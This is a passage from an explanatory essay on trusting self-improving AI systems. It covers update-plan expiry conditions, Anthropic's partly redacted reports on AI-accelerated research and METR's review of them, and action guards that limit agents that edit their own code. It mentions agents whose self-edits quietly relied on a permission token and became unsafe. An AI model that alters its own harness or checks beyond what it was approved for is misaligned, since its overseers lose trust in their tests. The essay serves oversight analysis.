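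Such a plan also needs expiry conditions. The permission check became unsafe because the service changed, even though the agent had stayed within its limits. A manufacturer could list the outside services, rules and patient groups its tests depend on, and suspend automatic updates when one of them changes. The plan should also end if the system changes its improvement mechanism or acceptance rule, because the regulator approved later updates assuming those parts would stay the same.

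### What laboratories disclose about their own research

Outsiders face a similar problem on a larger scale with AI companies, because the companies' models help build the next models and most of the evidence is private. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes handing over a growing share of AI development to AI systems. The company says it has not reached recursive self-improvement, which it defines as a system designing and developing its own successor without human help. It also reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, but code volume is a poor measure of research progress.

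Anthropic has committed to a more useful measure. Its safety policy sets two conditions for "dramatic acceleration", according to Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capabilities must be improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and the increase must plausibly be due to AI automating that research rather than to extra computing power or other resources.

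The public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report did not show how close the company's research was to doubling in speed. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the public version described research as significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's main indicators, which was compatible with the public wording.

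METR could make this comparison because Anthropic had given it the private report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. It also thought the models might already have crossed the early warning threshold. In May, METR had found that the previous risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey had a small sample and overly coarse questions.

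METR's longer study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), tried to measure the acceleration directly. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it for over eleven weeks. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said that 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not be surprising.

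The main published evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025 it has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that the earlier scores of Anthropic's models may have been too low, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

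METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. Whether this crosses Anthropic's threshold depends partly on how much of the doubling must come from AI and on whether METR's baseline period was the fastest before AI began to contribute much. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on this study, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. Anthropic said in a financial filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

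Readers cannot independently check METR's conclusion, because Anthropic had the right to redact private information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measurements, forecasts and details of bottlenecks among the missing material. METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, so readers at least know what kinds of evidence are missing.

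Other limits affected what METR itself could establish. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models. Bot Mutiny reports that, midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. METR acknowledged that criticising the redactions could affect its future access to companies.

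Commentators disagree about how independent METR's assessment is. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) calls it a report that Anthropic commissioned. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic invited METR, which does not accept payment for its work but does receive access and free use of models. Salvaggio's stronger objection is that the benchmarks mostly have answers that a program can check, while research also requires choosing good questions and recognising when an approach has failed. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help.

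One proposal is to show the private evidence to someone with the power to demand it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the report, but argues that Congress should see the full version. This would keep trade secrets from competitors without letting the company decide what its overseers can read.

The estimate also matters for audits of other systems, because if models improve twice as fast, an assessment that used to stay current for a year may be out of date in six months. But METR's assessment concerns the pace of research and is not evidence that any particular model is safe.

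### What earlier assurance still covers

One argument for trusting self-improving systems within tested limits is that people already rely on browsers and operating systems that update themselves, and few users ask who wrote each change. On this view, whether the current version passes good tests should matter much more to a buyer than whether a person or an agent edited it. The programs that became more efficient and stayed correct under full testing are evidence that this can work, at least on small tasks with exact rules.

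The opposing view is that a test result applies only to the version that produced it, so a system that changes itself loses that assurance. The programs that stored their permission had passed every test before the service changed. The original would have kept working after that change, although any software can break when its surroundings change. An agent may leave no record of an assumption such as relying on the token's version number, whereas a human programmer might have remembered it and warned the team when delegated permission was introduced.

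Some assurances still hold after an agent changes itself because they do not depend on its code. If an agent has no password for a customer database and no means of getting one, editing its own harness will not let it delete the records. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested a guard that checked each action as a program tried to carry it out. The guard prevented unauthorised actions however the program's code had changed, although some of the edited programs still failed to complete permitted work. An outsider can rely on this kind of limit as long as the guard, its rules and the agent's access stay the same.

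Claims about the agent's own behaviour go out of date much sooner. If a version handles 300 randomly chosen tasks without a serious error, its rate of serious errors on such tasks is probably below 1%, at 95% confidence. That result does not automatically apply to the next version, so a team whose agent replaces itself every week would need to run 15,600 tests a year to make the same claim about every version. If that is too many, the team can release new versions less often and let the agent keep experimenting where its mistakes do no harm.
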